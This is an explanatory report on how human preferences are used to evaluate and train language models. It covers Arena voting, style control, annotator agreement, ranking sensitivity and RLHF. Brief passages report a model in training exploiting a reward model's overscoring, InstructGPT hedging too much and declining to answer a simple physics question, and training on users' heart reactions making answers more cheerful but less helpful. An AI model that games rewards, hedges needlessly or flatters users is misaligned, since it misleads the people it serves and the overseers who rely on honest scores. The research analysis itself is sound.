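| Longer | Shorter, same accuracy | 60% |
| Longer, accuracy 7 | Shorter, accuracy 10 | 52% |
| Longer, accuracy 3 | Shorter, accuracy 7 | 35% |

Voters usually prefer a mostly accurate answer to a bad one, even if the bad one is longer. Their preference for a perfect answer over a mostly accurate one is much weaker, and extra length is enough to cancel it out. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 16% of users give accuracy no weight at all. That figure is uncertain, partly because two models often disagreed about answers in the middle of the scale.

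Arena has checked facts on a much larger scale. Its system breaks answers into claims, and search agents estimate the probability that each one is true. Arena had labelled more than two million claims by the time it launched a ranking based on these checks, on 14 July 2026 according to its *Product Changelog*. About 87% of the claims in ordinary text answers were true. Across models, factual accuracy was only weakly correlated with human preference, and most of the top models by votes lost points as Arena gave facts more weight. OpenAI's newest models were generally more factual than Anthropic's, but people generally preferred Anthropic's.

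The two analyses can both be right. Fradkin and colleagues compared individual answers, while Arena compared whole models, and accuracy varies much more between answers from one model than between models. If the leading models rarely give terrible answers, the remaining differences are mostly ones that voters miss. Preference votes are therefore better for identifying a model that often fails than for choosing the more accurate of two good ones.

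### Arena's style control

Length and formatting are possible confounders, features that sway a judgement without being the quality that people want to measure. Arena began to adjust for them in August 2024, when the project still belonged to LMSYS. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains the method, known as style control, which adds extra terms to the Bradley–Terry formula. With length alone, the formula becomes

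P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*s*A − *s*B + *γz*)))

The new symbols are *z*, the difference in length between the two answers, and *γ* (gamma), the effect of that difference on votes. LMSYS divided the difference by the combined length, because 20 extra words matter more in a short answer. For answers of 20 and 40 words, the result is 20/60, or 0.33, while for answers of 500 and 520 words it is 0.02. LMSYS then put these results on a standard scale.

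A computer fits *γ* and the strengths together. If A beats B more often when A's answers are longer than usual, the formula attributes the extra wins to length. A's adjusted rating then estimates how well A would do if both answers were the same length. The full version has similar terms for headings, bold text and lists.

In LMSYS's analysis, length had a coefficient of 0.249. Between two equally strong models, an answer longer by one standard deviation would win about 56% of the time. The coefficients for formatting were all 0.031 or less, so an answer with one standard deviation more of any one kind of formatting would win less than 51% of the time. The formatting coefficients were larger when LMSYS didn't control for length, because long answers tend to have more formatting.

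The adjustment changed several well-known models' positions.

| Model | All prompts: before | All prompts: after | Hard prompts: before | Hard prompts: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6th | 4th | 2nd | 1st |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16th | 10th | 14th | 7th |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6th | 6th | 4th | 3rd |
| GPT-4o mini | 6th | 11th | 4th | 11th |
| Grok-2 mini | 6th | 18th | 5th | 13th |

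The effects of style seem to last, but they don't carry over to every kind of task. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found that the style coefficients had stayed fairly stable in votes up to July 2025. In August 2025, Arena went back to the ordinary formula for its search ranking because style affected those votes differently.

The effect of tone is harder to isolate. Chen, Chiang and colleagues reported in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025) that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. But when they controlled for the models, length and formatting, the coefficient for a very positive tone was only 0.0285, so most of the apparent advantage came from other differences between the answers. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them.

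### When good answers are also longer

Style control doesn't separate a preference for length from a preference for what the extra words contain. Suppose longer answers to medical questions win 60% of votes. If the length alone impresses voters, the adjustment removes a bias. But if the longer answers win because they mention side effects that the shorter ones leave out, the adjustment takes away credit that the model earned. The formula makes the same correction either way because the votes and word counts are the same. LMSYS acknowledged this problem, noting that explaining the reasoning behind an answer can make it both longer and better.

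Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, examined about 137,000 votes from compar:IA, the French government's platform. Between otherwise equal models, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text would win about 54% of votes, or 53% after adjusting for length and language. Adjusting for formatting, length and language together moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking. On the live site, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

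If these adjustments mainly removed bias, the adjusted ranking should agree better with tests that don't rely on votes. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven benchmarks or benchmark indexes. After the adjustment for formatting, agreement was slightly lower on all seven, but every difference was within the margin of error. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, the correlation went from 0.717 to 0.703. Benchmarks are an imperfect check, since clear headings can make an answer easier to use without making it more correct. But the results give no reason to treat the adjusted ranking as the true one, and Zilinskas and colleagues sensibly recommend publishing both.

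They also found that bold text had a much weaker link with votes in longer conversations. Considering only formatting, they found that bold text's share of votes fell from about 57% after a single request to 52% after two or more. Voters may rely less on appearance once they have seen more of a model's work, but people who continue a conversation may also differ from those who stop.

A randomised experiment could test whether formatting affects votes. Researchers would show some voters an answer with bold text and others the same words without it, so any difference in votes would come from the formatting. Length is harder to test because adding words usually adds content. Researchers could compare an answer padded with repetition to one lengthened with useful detail, but someone would have to decide which details are useful.

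### Remedies

As a remedy, Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained and motivated annotators, or carefully combining the judgements of several annotators. Combining judgements can reduce the effect of random mistakes, but not of a bias that all the annotators share. If they all trust a confident tone, adding more annotators will make the combined score more precise but leave it just as biased.

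Some evidence suggests that expertise helps voters judge answers. The graduate students who rechecked Arena votes caught errors that voters had missed, though this may be due to their extra time and online checks as much as their knowledge. *SciArena* reports a length coefficient of 0.141 on its own platform, compared with 0.25 for Chatbot Arena and 0.33 for Search Arena. Its voters may be less impressed by long answers, or length may matter less for the questions they ask.

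When people rate tone and accuracy separately instead of giving one overall score, a pleasant tone can't cancel out a false statement. But they may still miss the false statement. In the experiment on tone, crowdworkers missed errors in assertive answers even though they were looking specifically for factual errors. Precise instructions and examples may help, and some developers also use detailed written criteria and expert graders.

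Tools may help more than better questions in judging facts. Arena's factuality ranking combines votes with automated checks, which have a weight of 25% by default. When both answers contain claims that the system can check, the answer whose claims have the higher average probability of being true wins the factual comparison. An answer with no such claims doesn't lose for leaving them out, so the ranking includes votes to penalise models that could otherwise do well on facts by saying very little.

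The choice of 25% is a judgement about how much people should care about accuracy, and more checking can't settle it. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* calls the checks "very pedantic" and points out that a detailed answer that is 90% true may help more than a thin one that is entirely true. An average also counts every claim equally. In the pedal example, the wrong spanner size would lower A's score as much as the wrong direction, although a cyclist would soon notice that the spanner didn't fit.

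Even a perfect fact-checker wouldn't measure whether an answer was useful. Hosking and colleagues suggest measuring usefulness more directly, under real-world conditions. An evaluator could ask the cyclist the next day whether the pedal came off. The law firm could record how much its lawyers changed each draft before sending it, and whether anyone later found a mistake. This would take longer than collecting votes, so it would make sense to reserve it for the few models that had already done well in comparisons and factual checks.

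## Disagreement between judges and change over time

Two of the law firm's lawyers may compare the same drafts and choose differently, and one of them may make a different choice a month later. Preferences can measure quality only if they are reliable, meaning that they stay roughly the same when another person judges or the same person judges again.

### How often judges agree

OpenAI's early studies found similar rates of agreement. The contractors whose comparisons trained InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group, who had neither supplied training data nor taken the same screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. In Stiennon and colleagues' study of Reddit summaries, researchers agreed 73% of the time. Two people choosing at random would agree 50% of the time, so these judges were about halfway between guessing and perfect agreement.

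More recent figures are no higher. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes 5,651 pairs of research reports, each judged by three experts. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Agreement also varied by subject. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, it was 0.50 for law and regulation and 0.35 for the arts.

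Many disagreements are fairly mild. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators judged the same 120 pairs of answers. In 63% of their disagreements, one annotator called a tie and the other picked a winner. When two annotators both picked a winner, they usually picked the same one. The researchers had left out a sixth annotator who agreed less with the others, so these results show slightly more agreement than there was among all six.

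People also disagree with their own earlier judgments. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat 75 of their own comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of cases, with 74% when they had originally called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. In some of the remaining cases, they may have switched to "about the same" rather than to the opposite answer. With so few comparisons, the overall figure has a margin of error of at least 11 points. Still, some of the disagreement between two people is probably inconsistency that would occur even if they had identical tastes.

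### What 72.6% agreement implies

Suppose that most annotators would prefer one of the two answers, and that each annotator picks it with probability *p*, independently of the others. Two annotators agree if both pick it or both miss it:

agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

If agreement is 0.726, *p* is about 0.84, so a single annotator matches the majority view about 84% of the time. A vote of three gets it right if at least two of them do:

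P(vote of three matches the majority view) = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*) ≈ 0.93

A vote of five would match it about 97% of the time. Pooling works well here because independent mistakes tend to cancel out.

The same arithmetic shows that a program can predict a person's preferences better than a second person can. Under these assumptions, a program that always picked the majority view would match a single expert about 83% of the time, which is higher than the 71.4% agreement rate that *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* treats as a practical upper bound. In the Reddit study, the reward model did slightly better than a second annotator on the feedback-trained model's summaries.

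All this assumes that people disagree because they make random mistakes. Other explanations would produce exactly the same agreement rate.

| Possible explanation for 72.6% agreement | Effect of adding annotators |
|---|---|
| Everyone has the same standard, but each person makes a random mistake 16% of the time | The vote gets closer and closer to the shared standard |
| On each pair, 84% of people really prefer one answer and 16% really prefer the other | The vote finds the majority's choice, but 16% still prefer the other answer |
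| 45% of pairs have an obvious winner, and people choose at random on the rest | The obvious pairs were already settled, and the rest remain toss-ups |

Researchers can't tell which explanation is right from an agreement rate alone. They would need many judgements of the same pair, including repeat judgements by the same people.

Pooling judgements makes their averages repeatable. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, split its human judgements into random halves and estimated preferences from each. The estimates were almost the same, with a reliability of 0.966 in one condition and 0.975 in the other, where 1 is perfect. But the halves can match even when judges disagree, as they would if the public always split 84 to 16. They would also match if all the annotators missed the same false statement, because the calculation counts the majority view as correct even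 when it is wrong.

### Mistakes and differences in taste

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined why annotators disagree, using two collections of comparisons, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people had judged each pair of answers. In 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, people preferred different answers and at least one of them had a strong preference.

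The researchers then sorted samples of the divided pairs by cause, allowing more than one cause for each. Length contributed to the disagreement in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, while errors contributed in 14% and 24%. In one pair, the answers to whether a gold or silver necklace made a better gift were 356 and 53 words long. Unclear requests were another common cause. When a user told a model to pretend to be a database server, one answer described the server and the other imitated its command prompt.

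Sorting disagreements also takes judgement, and the researchers agreed only moderately on the labels. They may also have missed errors that the annotators noticed. Even so, differences in taste and interpretation appeared too often to treat every minority vote as noise. Some of these disagreements would probably disappear if the people who wrote the requests judged the answers, since they know what they meant and how much they want to read.

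### Which groups disagree

Most collections of preferences contain little information about the people who supplied them. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains much more. For it, 1,500 people born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 models in late 2023. Participants chose what to talk about, but the researchers asked them to include topics connected with their values and some that people in their community would disagree about. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

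Participants had also rated beforehand, from 0 to 100, how important various qualities were in a model. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89. Alignment with the participant's own values averaged only 54, and those ratings varied widely. These general ratings correlated only weakly with the reasons people later gave for choosing particular answers, although the design of the task may partly explain this. A company that wants to know what its users prefer should probably watch them choose as well as ask them. The sample was more varied than most, but everyone spoke English, and it leaned towards white, Western and educated people.

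*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) used a much larger sample to compare groups directly. In the study, called HUMAINE, 23,404 participants in the United States and Britain compared 28 models. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns. They then picked a winner or a tie overall and on task performance and reasoning, communication style, how smoothly the conversation went, and trust and safety. The researchers weighted the answers to match census data.

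Age made the biggest difference to the rankings. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked first overall, did better with older participants.

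Some of these shifts are probably noise. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically tied, so a small change in score could move one of them several places. But the political and ethnic comparisons had the same problem, and their shifts were only about half as large, so age probably matters. It may matter partly because people of different ages ask about different things.

The five measures also varied in how well they separated the models. Participants called a tie 65% of the time on trust and safety, but only 10% on the overall result. An ordinary conversation about football or cooking may never test whether a model is safe, so the overall vote can clearly favor one model while containing almost no information about safety.

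HUMAINE covers only two countries and fairly short text conversations. Its authors work for Prolific, the platform that supplied the participants, so they have a commercial interest in showing that the choice of participants matters. The data are public, so other researchers can check the results.

### One ranking for a divided public

If groups prefer different models, a single ranking can serve some of them badly. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two populations and six models, A to F. In the first population, 60% of people rank the models A, B, C, D, E, F, and the other 40% rank them in reverse order. The second population consists of ten equal groups with more varied rankings, but everyone's favourite is A, B or C.

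Both publics produce the same result for every pair of models. For example, 60% of each prefer A to F. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the pairwise results, so it ranks the models from A to F for both. Anyone in the second public who tries the top three will find their favourite, but 40% of people in the first will find only the three models they like least.

Haghtalab and colleagues suggest a rule for avoiding this. For any number *k*, no more than 1/*k* of the public should prefer the same outside model to every model in the top *k*. If the top three are A, B and C, the limit is a third. In the first public, 40% prefer F to all three, so the ranking breaks the rule. Putting F in the top three would fix that.

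Their method produces rankings that nearly satisfy the rule, and it did better than the ordinary ranking in simulations based on Arena data. It needs several comparisons from each person, because single votes from different people can't show who belongs to which group. It also assumes that each person's preferences are consistent, which is doubtful if people change their minds after three days. The method serves a different purpose from an ordinary ranking, and a company that can buy only one model for everybody may still want the one with the broadest support.

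Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, looked for divisions in about 89,000 Arena votes in 116 languages and found much stronger agreement within language groups than in the votes as a whole. Five rankings together fitted over 96% of the votes to a chosen standard, compared with 21% for the single best ranking.

The gap is smaller than it looks. A vote counted as covered if any of the five rankings fitted it, so each vote had five chances, and the researchers tested the rankings on the same votes they used to build them. Small groups also make agreement look stronger, because a ranking of 52 models can fit a few dozen votes very closely by chance. Grouping by language did produce clearer rankings than random grouping, so there is probably a real difference, though not necessarily one of taste. A model may write better French than Arabic, and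 French and Arabic speakers would then be right to rank it differently.

Rankings for individuals are even harder to estimate. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) compared the overall ranking with separate rankings for 115 active Arena users. The average correlation was 0.43 using Elo ratings, which change after each vote, but only 0.04 using the Bradley–Terry formula. The paper concludes that the overall ranking does not reflect most individuals' preferences.

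That conclusion is too strong for the data. Some users had cast only 25 votes on 20 models, so their personal rankings would have differed by chance even if everyone had the same taste. The two formulas also gave very different results from the same votes, which suggests that the individual rankings are unstable. A better test would split each person's votes in half and check whether the rankings from the two halves are closer to each other than to the overall ranking.

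### How few votes can decide first place

First place can depend on very few votes, even in a large collection. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, developed a way to find the votes that most influence a ranking. They then removed those votes and recalculated the ratings to confirm their effect. In one set of Chatbot Arena data, removing two of 57,477 votes moved one version of GPT-4 from first place to second, behind another version.

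In both votes, the second-placed version had lost to a far weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. Upsets like these strongly affect Bradley–Terry ratings. The formula sets the ratings so that each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If a model has a 90% chance of winning, a win is 0.1 more than predicted and a loss is 0.9 less, so one upset lowers the rating about as much as nine expected wins raise it.

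The researchers ran the same test on other rankings, including two from sport.

| Ranking | Results removed to change first place | Share of all results |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| ATP tennis | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

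Huang and colleagues think MT-bench's ranking may have been harder to change because its 80 questions were carefully designed and its human judges were experts. But MT-bench also had only six models, and first place is harder to change when the leader is further ahead. The basketball result supports this second explanation, since nobody disputes who won a game, yet removing a tiny share of games still changed the top team.

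The result shows that the top two models were very nearly tied. It doesn't mean that losing any two votes at random would change the winner, because the test looks for the votes whose removal would affect the ranking most. Huang and colleagues cite research showing that deliberate manipulation of votes, a separate risk, can also change the top rankings.

### Rising standards

Judgements of the same model can change over time. In the 1,260,967 blind Arena votes that Chen and colleagues analysed, the share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair of unchanged models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. This is a large change, given that the share averaged 17.1% over the whole period.

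Adjusting for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts only reduced the rise to 1.63 points a month, so harder questions don't fully explain it. Changes to Arena's website don't explain it either, since the share also rose between those changes. Among 24,508 voters whose votes spanned at least a month, individual voters became harsher by 1.90 points a month, so the rise didn't come only from harsher people joining. When the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points a month. (The records identify voters by network address, so a few of them may be several people.) Voters who joined later were also harsher from their first recorded vote.

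In 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 percentage points a month, but among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share stayed flat, with a margin of error of about a quarter of a point a month. The stronger model's share had fallen in 2023, but there were far fewer votes then, and they covered only a small set of early models.

Chen and colleagues explain the difference with their threshold model, in which voters reject both answers if they rate even the better one below a threshold. Suppose a voter would give answer A 5 out of 10 and answer B 6. With a threshold of 5, the voter chooses B. If the voter gets used to better models and the threshold rises to 7, the voter marks the same two answers "both are bad". In this model, a higher threshold removes some comparisons from the count of wins but never turns a win for B into a win for A. The stronger model's overall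 share of wins could still change if it had won an unusually large or small share of the comparisons that dropped out.

Voters may also have learned to spot more faults, which would lower their opinion of both answers instead of raising the threshold. The votes are consistent with either explanation. The change seems to have been gradual, because voters were no harsher immediately after seeing a strong model. The data end in August 2024, so it isn't known whether standards have kept rising at the same rate.

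### Correcting for the change

Of 18 unchanged models with enough votes to check, 17 had a significant rise in "both are bad" votes. A company that tracked complaints about one of these models could easily conclude that the model had got worse.

The remedy is to keep some unchanged models in the comparisons as a reference. Suppose that over six months the share of "both are bad" votes rises from 15% to 23% in comparisons that include a company's model, and from 18% to 25% in comparisons between unchanged reference models. Stricter voters then probably account for seven points of the eight-point rise for the company's model, and only one point needs another explanation.

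Chen and colleagues tested this on the 18 models, using only pairs that didn't include the model being checked. The average rise dropped from 1.40 points a month to 0.19, but three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall. Saving a fixed set of requests and answers for people to judge again would be a stricter test, because the requests would stay the same too.

Rising standards also affect developers who reuse old ratings to train models. An answer that people accepted in 2023 might not be acceptable to similar people a year later. If a developer mixes labels from both years, a model may learn that a mediocre old answer and a much better new one are equally good. The Arena study measured rejections rather than scores out of five, but scores probably have the same problem because they also depend on the rater's standard at the time.

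Recording the date of each label would let developers correct for changes in raters' standards or give older labels less weight. Old comparisons, and differences between two scores that one person gave side by side, should be safer to reuse than individual scores, because a stricter rater would tend to mark both answers down. But if both answers were poor by current standards, training on an old comparison could teach a model to prefer the less bad one.

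## Using the same judgements to train the model

A law firm whose lawyers have compared 400 pairs of drafts can use the results to choose a model and to train one. The fifth premise in the case for human feedback is that the judgements people make to measure a model's outputs can also improve those outputs. The evidence for this is strong, although benchmarks can help train models too, and a model that people like more may do worse on tests.

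### Learning a reward from comparisons

A model's answers change during training, and people can't judge every new one. Developers therefore train a reward model on past human comparisons to predict how highly people would rate a new answer.

To make one, a developer usually takes an existing language model and replaces the layer that produces text with one that produces a single number, the reward. The developer then runs it on pairs of answers that people have compared, and adjusts it to reduce this loss:

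loss = −log σ(reward of the preferred answer − reward of the rejected answer)

Here σ is the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Suppose the reward model scores one answer 1.2 and another 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the model predicts a 69% chance that an annotator will prefer the first answer. The loss is 0.37 if the annotator did prefer the first answer and 1.17 if they preferred the second, in which case training makes a larger correction.

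Arena uses the formula to give each chatbot one strength. A reward model instead calculates a strength for each answer from its text, so it can score an answer that has never been in a comparison.

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the predictions carry over to new people. They split their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the annotators whose judgements they were trained on. That is close to the rate at which the annotators agreed with one another.

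Disagreement between annotators seems to do fairly little harm in training. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained chat models to play AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In one experiment, three annotators judged each pair of replies. The researchers trained one reward model on one randomly chosen judgement per pair and another only on pairs where all three annotators agreed. On unanimous test pairs, both models were right about 71% of the time, up from 67% without this training. Random mistakes seem to cancel out across a large set of training comparisons too.

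Reward models are less reliable on outputs that differ from those people have judged. One of Meta's reward models, trained on comparisons up to September 2024, was right on 72.5% of comparisons from its latest batch but only 56% to 58% of those from the next three. In comparisons that annotators made while chatting with a character, its accuracy on later batches was no better than chance. Accuracy recovered each time Meta added new comparisons to the training data, so developers have to keep collecting them as their models and the uses of those models change.

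### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

OpenAI's InstructGPT, from 2022, is the classic example of RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues started with GPT-3 and trained it in three steps:

1. **Demonstrations.** A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. **Rankings.** For 33,000 requests, the contractors ranked between four and nine outputs from best to worst. OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings.
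3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model answered requests from a further set of 31,000, which had no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm called PPO adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

A ranking of *K* outputs gives *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so four outputs give 6 pairs and nine give 36. These pairs overlap, so 36 pairs from one ranking contain much less information than 36 separate judgements. When OpenAI mixed and shuffled the pairs from different rankings, the reward model overfitted, learning the particular examples too closely to predict new ones well. OpenAI fixed this by processing all the pairs from each ranking together.

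The third step also included a penalty for straying from the model that had learned from demonstrations. Stiennon and colleagues had used the same method for Reddit summaries, with this formula:

total reward = reward − β × log(*p*new / *p*start)

Here *p*new is the probability that the model in training would write the answer, *p*start is the probability that the starting model would, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In an invented example where β is 0.1, one answer has a reward of 1.2 and has become 20 times more likely during training. Its penalty is 0.1 × log(20), or 0.3, which leaves a total of 0.9. Another answer has a reward of 1.5 but has become 1,000 times more likely. Its penalty is 0.69, so its total is only 0.81.

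The penalty keeps the language model's outputs similar to those the reward model was trained to score. It also makes the language model less likely to settle on a single way of answering. Without the penalty, training could push the language model towards strange answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly, a problem called over-optimisation.

This training took little computing power compared with the original model's training. Reinforcement learning for the largest version took 60 petaflop/s-days (a unit of computation), while GPT-3's original training took 3,640. Paying the contractors was an additional cost.

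### Gains in people's preferences

Annotators preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When InstructGPT also had 175 billion parameters, they preferred its answers to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons, plus or minus three points.

Part of this lead arose because GPT-3 often didn't attempt the task, since it had learned to continue text rather than follow instructions. When the researchers asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced more story prompts, while InstructGPT began the story. GPT-3 did better with a carefully written prompt that included examples of good answers, but people still preferred InstructGPT's output 71% of the time.

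The most useful comparison for the fifth premise is between InstructGPT and the model trained only on demonstrations. InstructGPT won 73% of the time, so learning from people's rankings added a good deal to what the model had gained by imitation.

The annotators who supplied the training data also did much of the judging, which could have inflated the results. But Ouyang and colleagues found that a separate group of annotators, who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Besides being preferred, InstructGPT made things up less often than GPT-3 (21% of the time compared with 41%) on tasks such as summarising a document, where an answer should use only the information provided.

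Stiennon and colleagues had found a similar benefit in summarisation. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human comparisons over the Reddit posters' own summaries 61% of the time. They preferred those from a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the posters' summaries, 43% of the time. The feedback-trained models benefited from writing longer summaries, and the researchers estimate that length explains about a third of the gap between the two types of training at 6.7 billion parameters. At that size, annotators gave a perfect score of 7 to 45% of the feedback-trained model's summaries and 20% of the imitation-trained model's.

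The instructions given to annotators also shape the model trained on their judgements. OpenAI told its contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this made InstructGPT hedge too much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately.

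### Lower scores on benchmarks

People's preference for the model rose, but its scores on several public benchmarks fell. In early versions of the training, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on the reading comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP, on HellaSwag, and on French-to-English translation.

OpenAI reduced the losses by mixing ordinary text from GPT-3's original training into the reinforcement learning. Scores improved on all the affected benchmarks and surpassed GPT-3's on HellaSwag, but they remained below GPT-3's on DROP, translation and a newer version of SQuAD. Strengthening the penalty for diverging from the starting model worked less well, because it lowered the rewards considerably and still didn't fully restore the reading scores.

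The two measures had moved in opposite directions, so they can't both be good measures of general quality, and each missed something important. Judging by these benchmarks alone, the training had made GPT-3 worse, even though the model had become far better at doing what customers asked. Someone who looked only at preferences wouldn't have noticed the lower reading and translation scores, or the repair, since mixing in ordinary text made little difference to annotators' preferences.

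Some of the lost marks may come from the form of the answers. A model that has learned to reply in full sentences can lose marks on a test that expects a few words from a passage. This change in form could still be a problem for a customer who needs short answers for a database.

Meta saw a larger drop with its character models. Nie and colleagues compared version 7 with the Llama model they had started from. The score on MATH, a set of difficult maths problems, fell from 68.0% to 50.5%, and the score on MBPP, a programming benchmark, fell from 86.0% to 66.6%. The win rate against GPT-4o in human comparisons rose from 37.4% for version 3 to 46.2% for version 7. Preference training may not have caused all the losses, because the models had also learned from example conversations, and most benchmark scores were stable or rising between versions 2 and 7. The lower maths score would matter to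 someone who asked the model for help with homework, though hardly to someone chatting with a fictional character.

### Rewards that a program can check

Developers can train models with benchmarks as well as with human feedback. If a maths question has a stored answer, a program can give a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and reinforcement learning can use that number in place of a reward model's score. For code, the program can base the reward on whether the code passes tests. These checked rewards are now widely used for maths and code, though the developer has to keep separate questions for the final evaluation.

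When a program can reliably check a language model's answers, it is usually a better choice than a reward model trained on people's judgements. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, points out that a program returns the same score every time, almost instantly and at very little cost. The developer also knows exactly what the reward is for. A reward model only approximates people's judgements, and a language model in training can find answers that the reward model scores too highly.

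But an automatic score is a good reward only if it captures what people want. Stiennon and colleagues found that people judged summaries optimised for ROUGE to be worse than those optimised for the reward model. Training on public datasets has a similar weakness, as InstructGPT showed when people preferred its outputs to those of the FLAN and T0 models. Tests have this weakness too, since they can pass code that maintainers would reject.

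Many developers use both kinds of reward. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), about an open model from the Chinese company StepFun, describes a system that pairs each checkable request with its own verifier. For other requests, a reward model trained on preference pairs compares the model's answer with a fixed reference answer. The verifier for a checkable request can also be a language model. For science and maths, this gave results 2.0% better on average than a standard answer-matching program, perhaps because a correct answer can take many forms.

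Rewards based on checks work best for problems with definite answers, code with thorough tests, and simple requirements such as a word limit. Preferences are more useful for tone, clarity and the choice of what to include. Some developers also use written criteria, which make parts of an open-ended task easier to check.

### Preferences in the training of current models

Leading developers still collect preferences, although they publish much less about their methods than OpenAI did in 2022. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives one of the fuller accounts. For ChatGPT, the company first trained a model on ideal answers from people or existing models. It then used reinforcement learning with several rewards, for answers that were correct, helpful and safe, that followed OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and that users liked. The weight of each reward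 affected the finished model's behaviour.

Anthropic pays workers on data platforms to help improve its models through "preference selection", according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the data used in the later stages of training, and Google (2026) uses the same description in a Gemini training summary from July. These documents show that both companies still use human preferences, but not how much those preferences contribute compared with checked rewards.

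Companies that use these models can also train them on their own preferences. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* describes a service in which the customer supplies requests, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. Google recommends it for subjective preferences that are hard to define with labels or teach through examples alone. The law firm could submit its lawyers' comparisons of contract clauses, though it should keep some back to test whether the training worked.

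### Training on users' reactions

Paid annotators follow a developer's guidelines and may not want what users want, so some developers also train on users' own reactions.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Meta's AI assistant. Users could respond to a message with a heart, called a Love reaction, but did so for only about 0.1% of messages. The researchers assembled a million examples, 10% of which had a Love reaction, and trained a reward model on them to predict the chance that an answer would receive one.

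They first used the reward model to evaluate models. For ten versions of the assistant, they compared the average predicted score on a fixed set of 10,000 requests with the change in Love reactions when real users tried each version. The correlation was 0.95, which is good evidence, even with only ten versions, that the reward model could predict which version would attract more Love reactions. But it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so it measured only one aspect of quality.

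The researchers then trained three versions of the model, each with a different weight on the Love reward. The other rewards, for helpfulness and safety, came from annotators' judgements. Meta randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million requests.

| Weight on the Love reward | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline |
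| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% |

Meta assigned the users at random, so the training almost certainly caused the 28% rise in Love reactions (margin of error about 19% to 37%), from roughly 10 per 10,000 messages to 13. The helpfulness score fell at the same time, so users and annotators were rewarding partly different things. The answers became more cheerful, and the largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and companionship, while people asking simple factual questions probably gained very little.

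Nie and colleagues, also at Meta, did not use reactions as a direct reward for their character models. They found that users tended to give a thumbs-up to a final answer but not to the clarifying question that had made it possible, so a reward model trained on those clicks favoured long answers over questions. They therefore based the main reward on annotators' comparisons and used predictions of users' behaviour only to help choose which sampled answers to train on.

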